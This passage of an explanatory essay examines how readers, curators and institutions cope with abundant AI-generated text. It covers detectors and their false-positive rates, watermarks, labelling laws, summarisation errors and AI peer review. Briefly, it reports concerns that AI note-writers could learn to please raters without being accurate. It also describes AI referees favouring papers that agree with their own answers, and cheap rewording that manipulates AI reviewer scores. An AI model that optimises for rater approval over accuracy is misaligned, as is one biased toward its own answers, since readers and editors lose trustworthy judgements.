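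*rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)*

The software behind X's Community Notes estimates raters' viewpoints from who has agreed with whom in earlier ratings, so nobody has to state a political opinion. If only one camp likes a note, the software attributes the good ratings to shared viewpoints, and the note's helpfulness score stays low. X shows a note when that score is high enough.

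Suppose 80 raters belong to one camp and 20 to the other, and raters within each camp are equally lenient. In a simplified version of the formula, a note's helpfulness is the average of the two camps' approval rates.

| | Larger camp | Smaller camp | All raters | Average of the camps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Note A | 76 of 80 approve | 2 of 20 approve | 78% | 52.5% |
| Note B | 56 of 80 approve | 14 of 20 approve | 70% | 70% |

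Note A would win a vote, but the formula prefers Note B.

Slaughter and colleagues reported in 2025 that people reposted a post roughly half as often after a note appeared on it, but much of a post's spread usually comes before the note. Most proposed notes never appear, and on divisive subjects an accurate note can be kept from appearing because one camp rejects it. A note accepted across camps can also be false.

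In July 2025, X began a trial in which AI programs could propose notes and people continued to rate them. AI can write notes faster and for more posts, but that gives raters more notes to evaluate. Li and colleagues, from X and several universities, warned in 2025 that AI notes could overwhelm raters and discourage human writers. They also warned that an AI system could learn to write notes that please raters without being accurate.

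### Labels for human work

If readers prefer human writing, publishers could label it. In January 2025, the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books. The mark relies largely on authors' own word.

The law professor Salomé Viljoen, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, doubts that voluntary labels will stay accurate. Readers want human work, AI can imitate it for far less money, and few readers will notice the difference. Publishers therefore gain from announcing a labelling policy but have little reason to enforce it, which Viljoen calls "humanwashing". If a false label brought in $1,000 and inspectors caught one in 50, the penalty would have to be about $50,000 to make cheating unprofitable.

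A dispute at the American newspaper chain McClatchy shows that a human byline can be valuable to a publisher. In April 2026, the company introduced a tool that turns its journalists' reporting into additional articles, and it wanted to publish these articles under the journalists' names. One executive said that human bylines would show "authority" and help the articles rank higher on Google. Journalists at several of its papers then withheld their bylines. Viljoen would prefer laws that require companies to disclose AI content, because the companies know how they made it and readers can only guess.

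### Who gets left out

Any system of selection gives some people power over what others read, and those people can be wrong for a long time. Weedon and colleagues note that critics dismissed tabloids, memes and reality television before recognising that they mattered. The best protection is to have many curators. If ten editors each have a 50% chance of rejecting a good text, and they decide independently, all ten will reject only about one good text in 1,000. The real figure would be higher, because editors who share tastes or blocklists are not independent. Readers who choose no curator still have their reading selected for them by a search engine or a feed.

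Selection by trusted people could put newcomers at a particular disadvantage. *Machines in the Margins* (2025) reports that new Wikipedia editors may need a more experienced editor's approval before they can post an article. AI could have helped them catch up, but *LLMs in Wikipedia* (2025) found in interviews that newcomers had not yet developed the judgement to make AI text fit the encyclopedia's standards. Curators can read an unknown writer's text, whereas the readers in Kuhle's model could judge only by reputation. An editor with an hour a day could reserve ten minutes for unknown writers, chosen at random. At three minutes per text, the editor could read three a day, or about 1,000 a year. If the editor then vouched for contributors whose first work was good, they would not have to compete for those places again.

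People can also lose good work because it looks like AI. In *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, someone who has edited Wikipedia for 16 years describes being falsely accused over an article they had mostly written themselves, and a "bruising" attempt to clear their name. One account can't show how common this is, but a calculation suggests it could happen often. According to a guide by WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group of Wikipedia volunteers who look for AI text, even heavy users of AI judge only about 90 per cent of articles correctly. Brooks et al. (2024) found signs of AI in just over 5 per cent of new English Wikipedia articles. If 50 of 1,000 new articles are AI-generated and a reviewer is right about 90 per cent of each kind, the reviewer will accuse 45 AI articles and 95 human ones.

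Wikipedia's March 2026 rule warns reviewers not to act on writing style alone. Wiki Education's procedure handles false accusations better, because an author can answer one by showing that the sources support the text. The same test would let in accurate AI-assisted work, which Wikipedia's general ban excludes. 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles* describes an AI agent that complained on its own blog that its edits had cited verifiable sources. Even if that was true, a volunteer would have had to open those sources to find out. A rule based on origin takes volunteers less time to apply than one based on accuracy, which is the best argument for it while they are short of time. That argument is weaker if the person submitting the text has already checked it against its sources.

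Curation can also exhaust the people who do it. By March 2026, so many of Wikipedia's administrative reports involved AI that editors "were being overwhelmed", according to an editor quoted in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Recruiting more volunteers helps, but experienced ones have to train them. Rules that require less judgement per item, such as speedy deletion and presumptive removal, save more time, as do limits on how much each person can submit. Paid editors may last longer, but their salaries need funding.

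If that money comes from subscriptions, people who can't afford them are left with whatever the open web offers, and the Süddeutsche Zeitung's success in retaining subscribers doesn't help them. But selection can be free to readers if others pay for it. Wikipedia relies on donations and volunteers, and Germany's public broadcasters, ARD and ZDF, rely on a compulsory household fee. People who took the newspaper's ordinary quiz rated their trust in the public broadcasters at 2.8 and in the newspaper at 2.9, on a scale from 0 to 3.

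## Software that screens, summarises and checks

Premise 1, that the effort of producing text has fallen much further than the effort required of readers, holds best for people who read unaided. An LLM could cut the 2,000-word supplier report to 240 words, so that each of the 100 colleagues would need one minute to read it instead of 8.4, saving about 12 hours in total. AI can also speed up checking. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) that the organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, used AI to generate reviews of 22,977 papers in less than a day for under $1 each.

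There are good reasons to expect the imbalance to shrink. A model that writes better usually also reads better, so progress in AI helps readers as well as writers. A report that costs four cents to generate can't get much cheaper, but the $420 worth of time that 100 colleagues spend reading it could fall a lot. Shah thinks the obstacle is that incentives currently favour writing, so too few people work on the reading side. Monperrus's rule, "never pair an infinite producer with a finite checker", supports letting machines do the checking.

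How much software helps a reader today depends on whether it is screening texts, summarising them or checking them for mistakes.

### How detectors recognise AI text

The simplest detector uses a language model to calculate how predictable the words in a text are. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* describes this method and newer ones. AI text tends to be more predictable than human text, but some good human writing is predictable too. Commercial detectors such as Pangram instead use a neural network trained to tell many human texts from closely matching AI ones. In the company's own account, *How does Pangram work?*, Aerts (2026) compares this to identifying an author, because each model makes characteristic choices.

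The best detectors now rarely mistake human writing for AI text. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), Pangram flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts of scientific papers. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram and its competitor GPTZero made no mistakes on 200 human and 200 AI texts. Other detectors do worse. In the test by Epoch AI, Originality.ai flagged 19 of 495 human passages, or 3.8 per cent, according to The Decoder. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 per cent of human texts.

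The share of AI text that a detector misses is much less predictable. In the study of scientific abstracts, various models also rewrote human abstracts, and Pangram's miss rate depended strongly on the model. It labelled about four in five of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites as fully human. If two authors used AI in the same way but chose different models, an editor who relied on Pangram would therefore treat them very differently.

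The result can also depend on how much of a text the detector examines. deBoer (2026), in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, describes how Pangram labelled a passage of about 300 words from one of his old essays as entirely AI-written, then labelled the whole essay of about 5,000 words as entirely human, with high confidence both times. deBoer says he wrote all of it himself. This is one case, but an editor who had seen only the first result might have accused him of using AI.

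### What a 1 per cent error rate means

Suppose 10,000 people submit one text each. A detector catches 90 per cent of the AI texts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the human ones. The chance that a flagged text is human depends on how common AI text is:

| Share of texts written by AI | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Human share of flagged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 52% |
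| 10% | 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 1% |

In the first row, an editor who rejected every flagged text would reject more human texts than AI ones. At the false-positive rate of 0.02 per cent from the study of abstracts, the detector would flag only about two of the 9,900 human texts. Given the sampling uncertainty, the true rate could be as high as 0.11 per cent, in which case it would flag about 11 human texts.

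A person's risk of being falsely flagged grows with the number of texts they submit. If an honest applicant sends five essays and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false flag, the chance of at least one is almost 5 per cent. The false-positive rate also depends on which results count as a flag, since GPTZero and Pangram can label a text "mixed" as well as "AI" or "human". *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found that GPTZero's false-positive rate rose about tenfold when the researchers counted mixed results and accepted lower confidence.

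High overall accuracy can hide these problems. When 1 per cent of texts are AI-written, a program that labels every text human is 99 per cent accurate but detects none of the AI-written ones. The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, therefore insists on seeing false positives and false negatives together. She also distrusts perfect scores, because the detector's training data may have included the test texts. In her view, false accusations do particular harm to Black authors, who already face impossible demands to prove their credibility. Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution decide what rate of false accusations it can accept, then compare detectors at that limit. In their tests, only Pangram met a limit of 0.5 per cent without losing accuracy.

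### Watermarks and labelling laws

A watermark lets a model's owner recognise the model's output without guessing from style. In a method that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023, a secret rule picks half the vocabulary before each new word, and the model slightly favours words from that half. An unwatermarked 200-word text contains about 100 favoured words on average, and the probability that it contains 140 or more is less than one in 100 million. Google uses a related method, SynthID, in Gemini.

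False positives in watermark detection can be extremely rare, but the absence of a watermark shows very little, because the text may come from a model that doesn't add one. Bender argues that compulsory watermarks with large penalties would have made a real difference. Developers who let people download their models would still struggle to ensure that every copy complied. Provenance labels, which are signed records of how a file was made, suit images better than text, because the record is lost when someone copies the words into an email.

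Labelling laws differ in whether they cover text. Since September 2025, China has required AI-generated content, including text, to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file data. California's AI Transparency Act covers images, video and audio but not text. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to mark their systems' output, including text, in a form that software can read. The Act set August 2026 as the start date, but the European Commission later proposed giving existing systems more time. Anyone who publishes AI text to inform people about matters of public interest must also disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

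That exception brings the European rule close to Willison's definition of slop as unreviewed content. It lets a careful newspaper use AI without a label but requires one from a site that publishes raw output. But regulators would struggle to tell whether a review took an hour or ten seconds. The rule also doesn't cover the analyst's unread twelve-page report, because it went to one manager and not to the public.

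### Origin is not quality

Even a perfect detector would show only where a text came from. It would flag the engineer's note on the pump failure and pass a careless note a colleague typed by hand.

The journal Organization Science shows how much this matters in practice. Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *More Versus Better*, used Pangram to score the abstracts of papers submitted after ChatGPT's release. They then looked at how often editors, who probably did not know the scores, invited authors to revise:

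| AI score | Papers | Invited to revise |
|---|---|---|
| Below 15% | 2,754 | 11.9% |
| 15 to 30% | 771 | 13.1% |
| 30 to 70% | 717 | 5.6% |
| Above 70% | 473 | 3.2% |

Papers with high scores did much worse, so the score says something about quality. But if the journal had automatically rejected every paper scoring above 70 per cent, it would have lost 15 that its editors thought worth revising. It would also have screened out only about a tenth of the papers it eventually rejected, because most of those had low scores. Gartenberg and colleagues found no significant link between AI use and rejection when they compared papers by the same authors. Heavy AI use may therefore be more common among authors whose papers would have been weaker anyway.

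A detector is still useful for deciding which texts to check first. It can also measure trends across thousands of texts, where a few mistakes matter less.

### Expanding a note and condensing it again

Summarising software shortens human and AI text alike, so it doesn't need to identify which is which. It can also condense what another AI has just expanded. Suppose a manager writes a 40-word note that makes four points: supplier B is cheaper, it delivered late twice last year, he prefers supplier A, and he wants objections by Friday. His AI turns this into a 600-word email. A colleague's AI condenses the email to 40 words, which she reads in ten seconds.

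The exchange takes almost no effort, but either AI can lose something. If each keeps any given point intact 95 per cent of the time, all four points reach the colleague intact only about two-thirds of the time. If 100 colleagues use their own summarisers, about five will get a summary that omits or misstates the Friday deadline even when it was in the email, and they won't know that the others read something different.

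The longer email can also include claims the manager never meant to make. His AI has only the note to work from, so anything else it writes is general knowledge or invention. If it adds that supplier B has a good reputation for quality, the summary may include that sentence, and the colleague will take it for the manager's opinion. His doubts can also disappear, so that "I slightly prefer A" becomes "I recommend A".

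Sending the original note would usually be better. It takes ten seconds to read, every colleague sees the same words, and anyone who wants general background can ask an AI for it. A longer version is worthwhile if the manager adds something his colleagues don't have, such as the delivery records. AI can also help someone who struggles to write clearly in a second language, but the result doesn't need to be fifteen times as long.

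Many people expand their notes because a short message can look rude or lazy. Once recipients summarise everything, they no longer see the length, so the sender gains nothing from it. But stopping alone is sometimes risky, since an applicant who sends three lines when everyone else sends a page may lose the job. The employer can solve this by asking every applicant for three lines.

### When many papers share one AI's mistake

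Someone may ask an AI to summarise hundreds of papers on a research question. Kuhle models when such a summary will be right. In the model, the question has two possible answers and many papers address it. Careful papers each have the same chance of being right, above one half, and their errors are independent. The remaining papers all copy one AI's answer. The summary reports whichever answer most papers give.

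The summary is right whenever the AI is right, but when the AI is wrong, only careful papers can give the right answer. In that case, if *q* is the share of careful papers that are right and *s* is the share of all papers that copy the AI, the right answer appears in (1 − *s*) × *q* of the papers. This is a majority only if *s* is below 1 − 1/(2*q*). When careful papers are right 80 per cent of the time, this threshold is 37.5 per cent.

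Below the threshold, the summary of a large literature is almost always right, so it is more reliable than any single paper. Above the threshold, the summary is right only when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the summary's error rate jumps from almost zero to 10 per cent, and when the summary is wrong, everyone who relies on it makes the same mistake.

AI referees can lower the threshold. In Kuhle's model, they accept every paper that agrees with their own answer but only some of those that disagree, whether or not the disagreeing papers are right. If they accept a fraction *r* of the disagreeing papers, the threshold becomes 1 − 1/(*q*(1 + *r*)). With *q* at 0.8 and *r* at one half, it drops to about 17 per cent. The table shows what happens with 1,000 papers when the AI is wrong:

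| Papers copying the AI | Right and wrong papers, no AI referees | Right and wrong papers, after AI referees |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 720 and 280 | 360 and 280 |
| 200 | 640 and 360 | 320 and 360 |
| 300 | 560 and 440 | 280 and 440 |
| 400 | 480 and 520 | 240 and 520 |

If the referees accept fewer than a quarter of the papers that disagree with them, the summary repeats the AI's mistake even when every author was careful.

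The model counts only papers that adopt the AI's answer without independent work, so these thresholds don't show how much AI a scientist can safely use. If half of AI-assisted papers copied the answer and the other half were based on independent work, the share of AI-assisted papers could reach 75 per cent before the summary failed. A real summariser could be more reliable than the model predicts if it weighs evidence instead of counting papers, but it will fail sooner if it favours its own earlier answer.

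There is some evidence that models make the same mistakes. Kuhle cites a 2025 comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. There is less evidence that AI referees favour papers that agree with the model's own answers. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that AI reviewers may give lower scores to papers that mainly expose failures or risks, even when experts rated them as highly as other papers. But such papers don't necessarily contradict the model's answers. A direct test would give AI referees pairs of papers with equally good evidence, one agreeing with the model's own answer and one disagreeing, and compare their decisions.

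Kuhle's main remedy is to let summaries draw on preprints that no AI referee has filtered, which restores the threshold of 37.5 per cent. Giving AI-written papers less weight can also help. If half the papers copied the AI, the summary would stay correct as long as each copying paper counted for less than 0.6 of a careful one. Whether AI wrote a paper doesn't show its quality, but it matters here because ten papers that copy one model provide no more independent evidence than one.

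### How good are AI reviewers?

Reviewing a paper means finding its faults and deciding whether they matter, which is harder than summarising it. At AAAI-26, each paper received one labelled AI review alongside its human ones. Biswas and colleagues collected 5,834 survey responses from authors, reviewers and organisers. About 54 per cent of those who judged the AI reviews found them useful, and 20 per cent did not. People rated AI reviews higher than human ones for spotting technical errors, by 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2. But they also thought AI reviews overemphasised minor issues, and 49 per cent of the reviewers and organisers said the AI had missed something a human would probably have caught. Participation was voluntary, so the respondents may not be typical. The AI replaced no human reviewers, so the pilot doesn't show how much of their time it could save.

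In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms from human and AI reviews of 82 papers in Nature and its sister journals. GPT-5.2 scored 60 per cent on a combined measure of correctness, importance and evidence, compared with 48 per cent for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

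Two AI reviewers also raised the same issues more often than two humans did (an overlap of 21 per cent compared with 3 per cent), so a second AI reviewer adds less than a second person would. The scientists spent 469 hours rating the criticisms, or about nine and a half minutes on each. At that rate, an editor would take over 45 minutes to assess an AI review with five criticisms, so a review can also take longer to check than to produce.

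The most favourable results come from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026), which compared reviews by Claude Opus 4.8 with 134 reviews that well-paid experts had written for 124 draft papers. The AI reviews scored better on every criterion and contained about a third as many incorrect claims. Another AI model, GPT-5.5, judged the reviews, but former journal editors judged a sample and also preferred the AI ones. The experiment did not test whether following the AI's advice improved the papers.

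An AI reviewer that writes good criticism may still recommend the wrong decision. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability*, Hamroun (2026) asked four models to review 200 papers already published in journals such as Nature, Science and Cell. The most lenient model recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5 per cent of the papers, and the harshest did so for all of them. A published paper can have serious faults, so a harsh recommendation isn't necessarily wrong, but the models can't all be right when they disagree this much. Hamroun also planted one serious flaw in each paper. The least successful model caught 17 per cent of these flaws and the most successful caught 60.5 per cent.

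### How many reviews already involve AI?

Many reviewers use AI without waiting for permission. Gartenberg and colleagues found signs of it in over 30 per cent of recent reviews at Organization Science. Pangram classed 21 per cent of reviews for the ICLR 2026 conference as fully AI-generated.

In a randomised experiment at ICML 2026, another large machine-learning conference, the organisers banned some reviewers from using LLMs and allowed others limited help (Dudík, 2026, *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). In a survey afterwards, 22.5 per cent of those under the ban admitted to using one anyway, and 36.5 per cent of those allowed limited help had used one in a way the rules prohibited. These results support the claim in the title of *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026).

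The two policies led to almost the same scores and decisions, but reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5 to 7 per cent longer. Because many reviewers ignored the ban, the experiment compared different amounts of AI use and can't show what would happen without any. At Organization Science, reviews with more AI text were harder to read than other reviews of the same paper, and they discussed theory more and data less. The reviews with more AI text had no clear effect on whether papers were rejected, perhaps because editors gave them little weight.

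### Tests that a machine can run

AI checking is most useful where a machine or a short calculation can confirm what the AI has found. Computer-checked proofs are the clearest example. An AI can also look for mistakes in ordinary mathematical papers by searching for a counterexample, a case in which a theorem is false. Finding a counterexample can be very hard, but checking it is often easy. For example, the number 9 disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime, because 9 is 3 × 3.

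Researchers at MathArena, which tests AI on mathematics, had GPT-6.1 Sol search arXiv papers for counterexamples to their main theorems, though failing to find one doesn't prove a theorem true. Gehrunger, one of the researchers, describes the results in *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026). The model reported major errors in about 6 per cent of 656 papers from January 2025 to July 2026, but in only 1.5 per cent of 137 papers from August and September 2026. Gehrunger thinks some authors had already run an AI check and corrected what it found. If so, they spared later readers the work of finding those errors. But AI may also be worse at spotting mistakes in arguments that AI helped to write, and the lower figure represents only two papers.

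Automated fact-checkers do something similar for ordinary prose. They split a text into separate claims, search for evidence on each and judge whether the evidence supports it. In *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024), Wei and colleagues found that their program agreed with human checkers on 72 per cent of claims. Of 100 disagreements they examined, the program was right in 76. It also cost less than a twentieth as much as the human checkers. Most of the claims were factual ones that a web search could settle, whereas some of the deliberately misleading articles in VEX-Bench can't be checked that way.

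There is less to check software's judgements against when it assesses whether a paper is original or important. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess finance papers from two leading 2024 meetings. The model's ratings of correctness and clarity helped predict which papers top journals would publish within two years, but its ratings of originality and significance did not improve the prediction. Newer models may do better, but it would be hard to tell how much better, because journal decisions are an imperfect measure of importance.

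Judgements like these are also easier to manipulate than checks for specific errors, such as a counterexample to a theorem, which rewording an abstract would not fix. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, found that superficially rewording an abstract could raise a paper's score from an AI reviewer by up to 1.31 points out of 10. The rewording took about five minutes and cost about $1 per paper, roughly what AAAI-26 paid for an AI review. If journals relied on such scores, authors would have a reason to write for the software, and editors would have to check its reviews more carefully.
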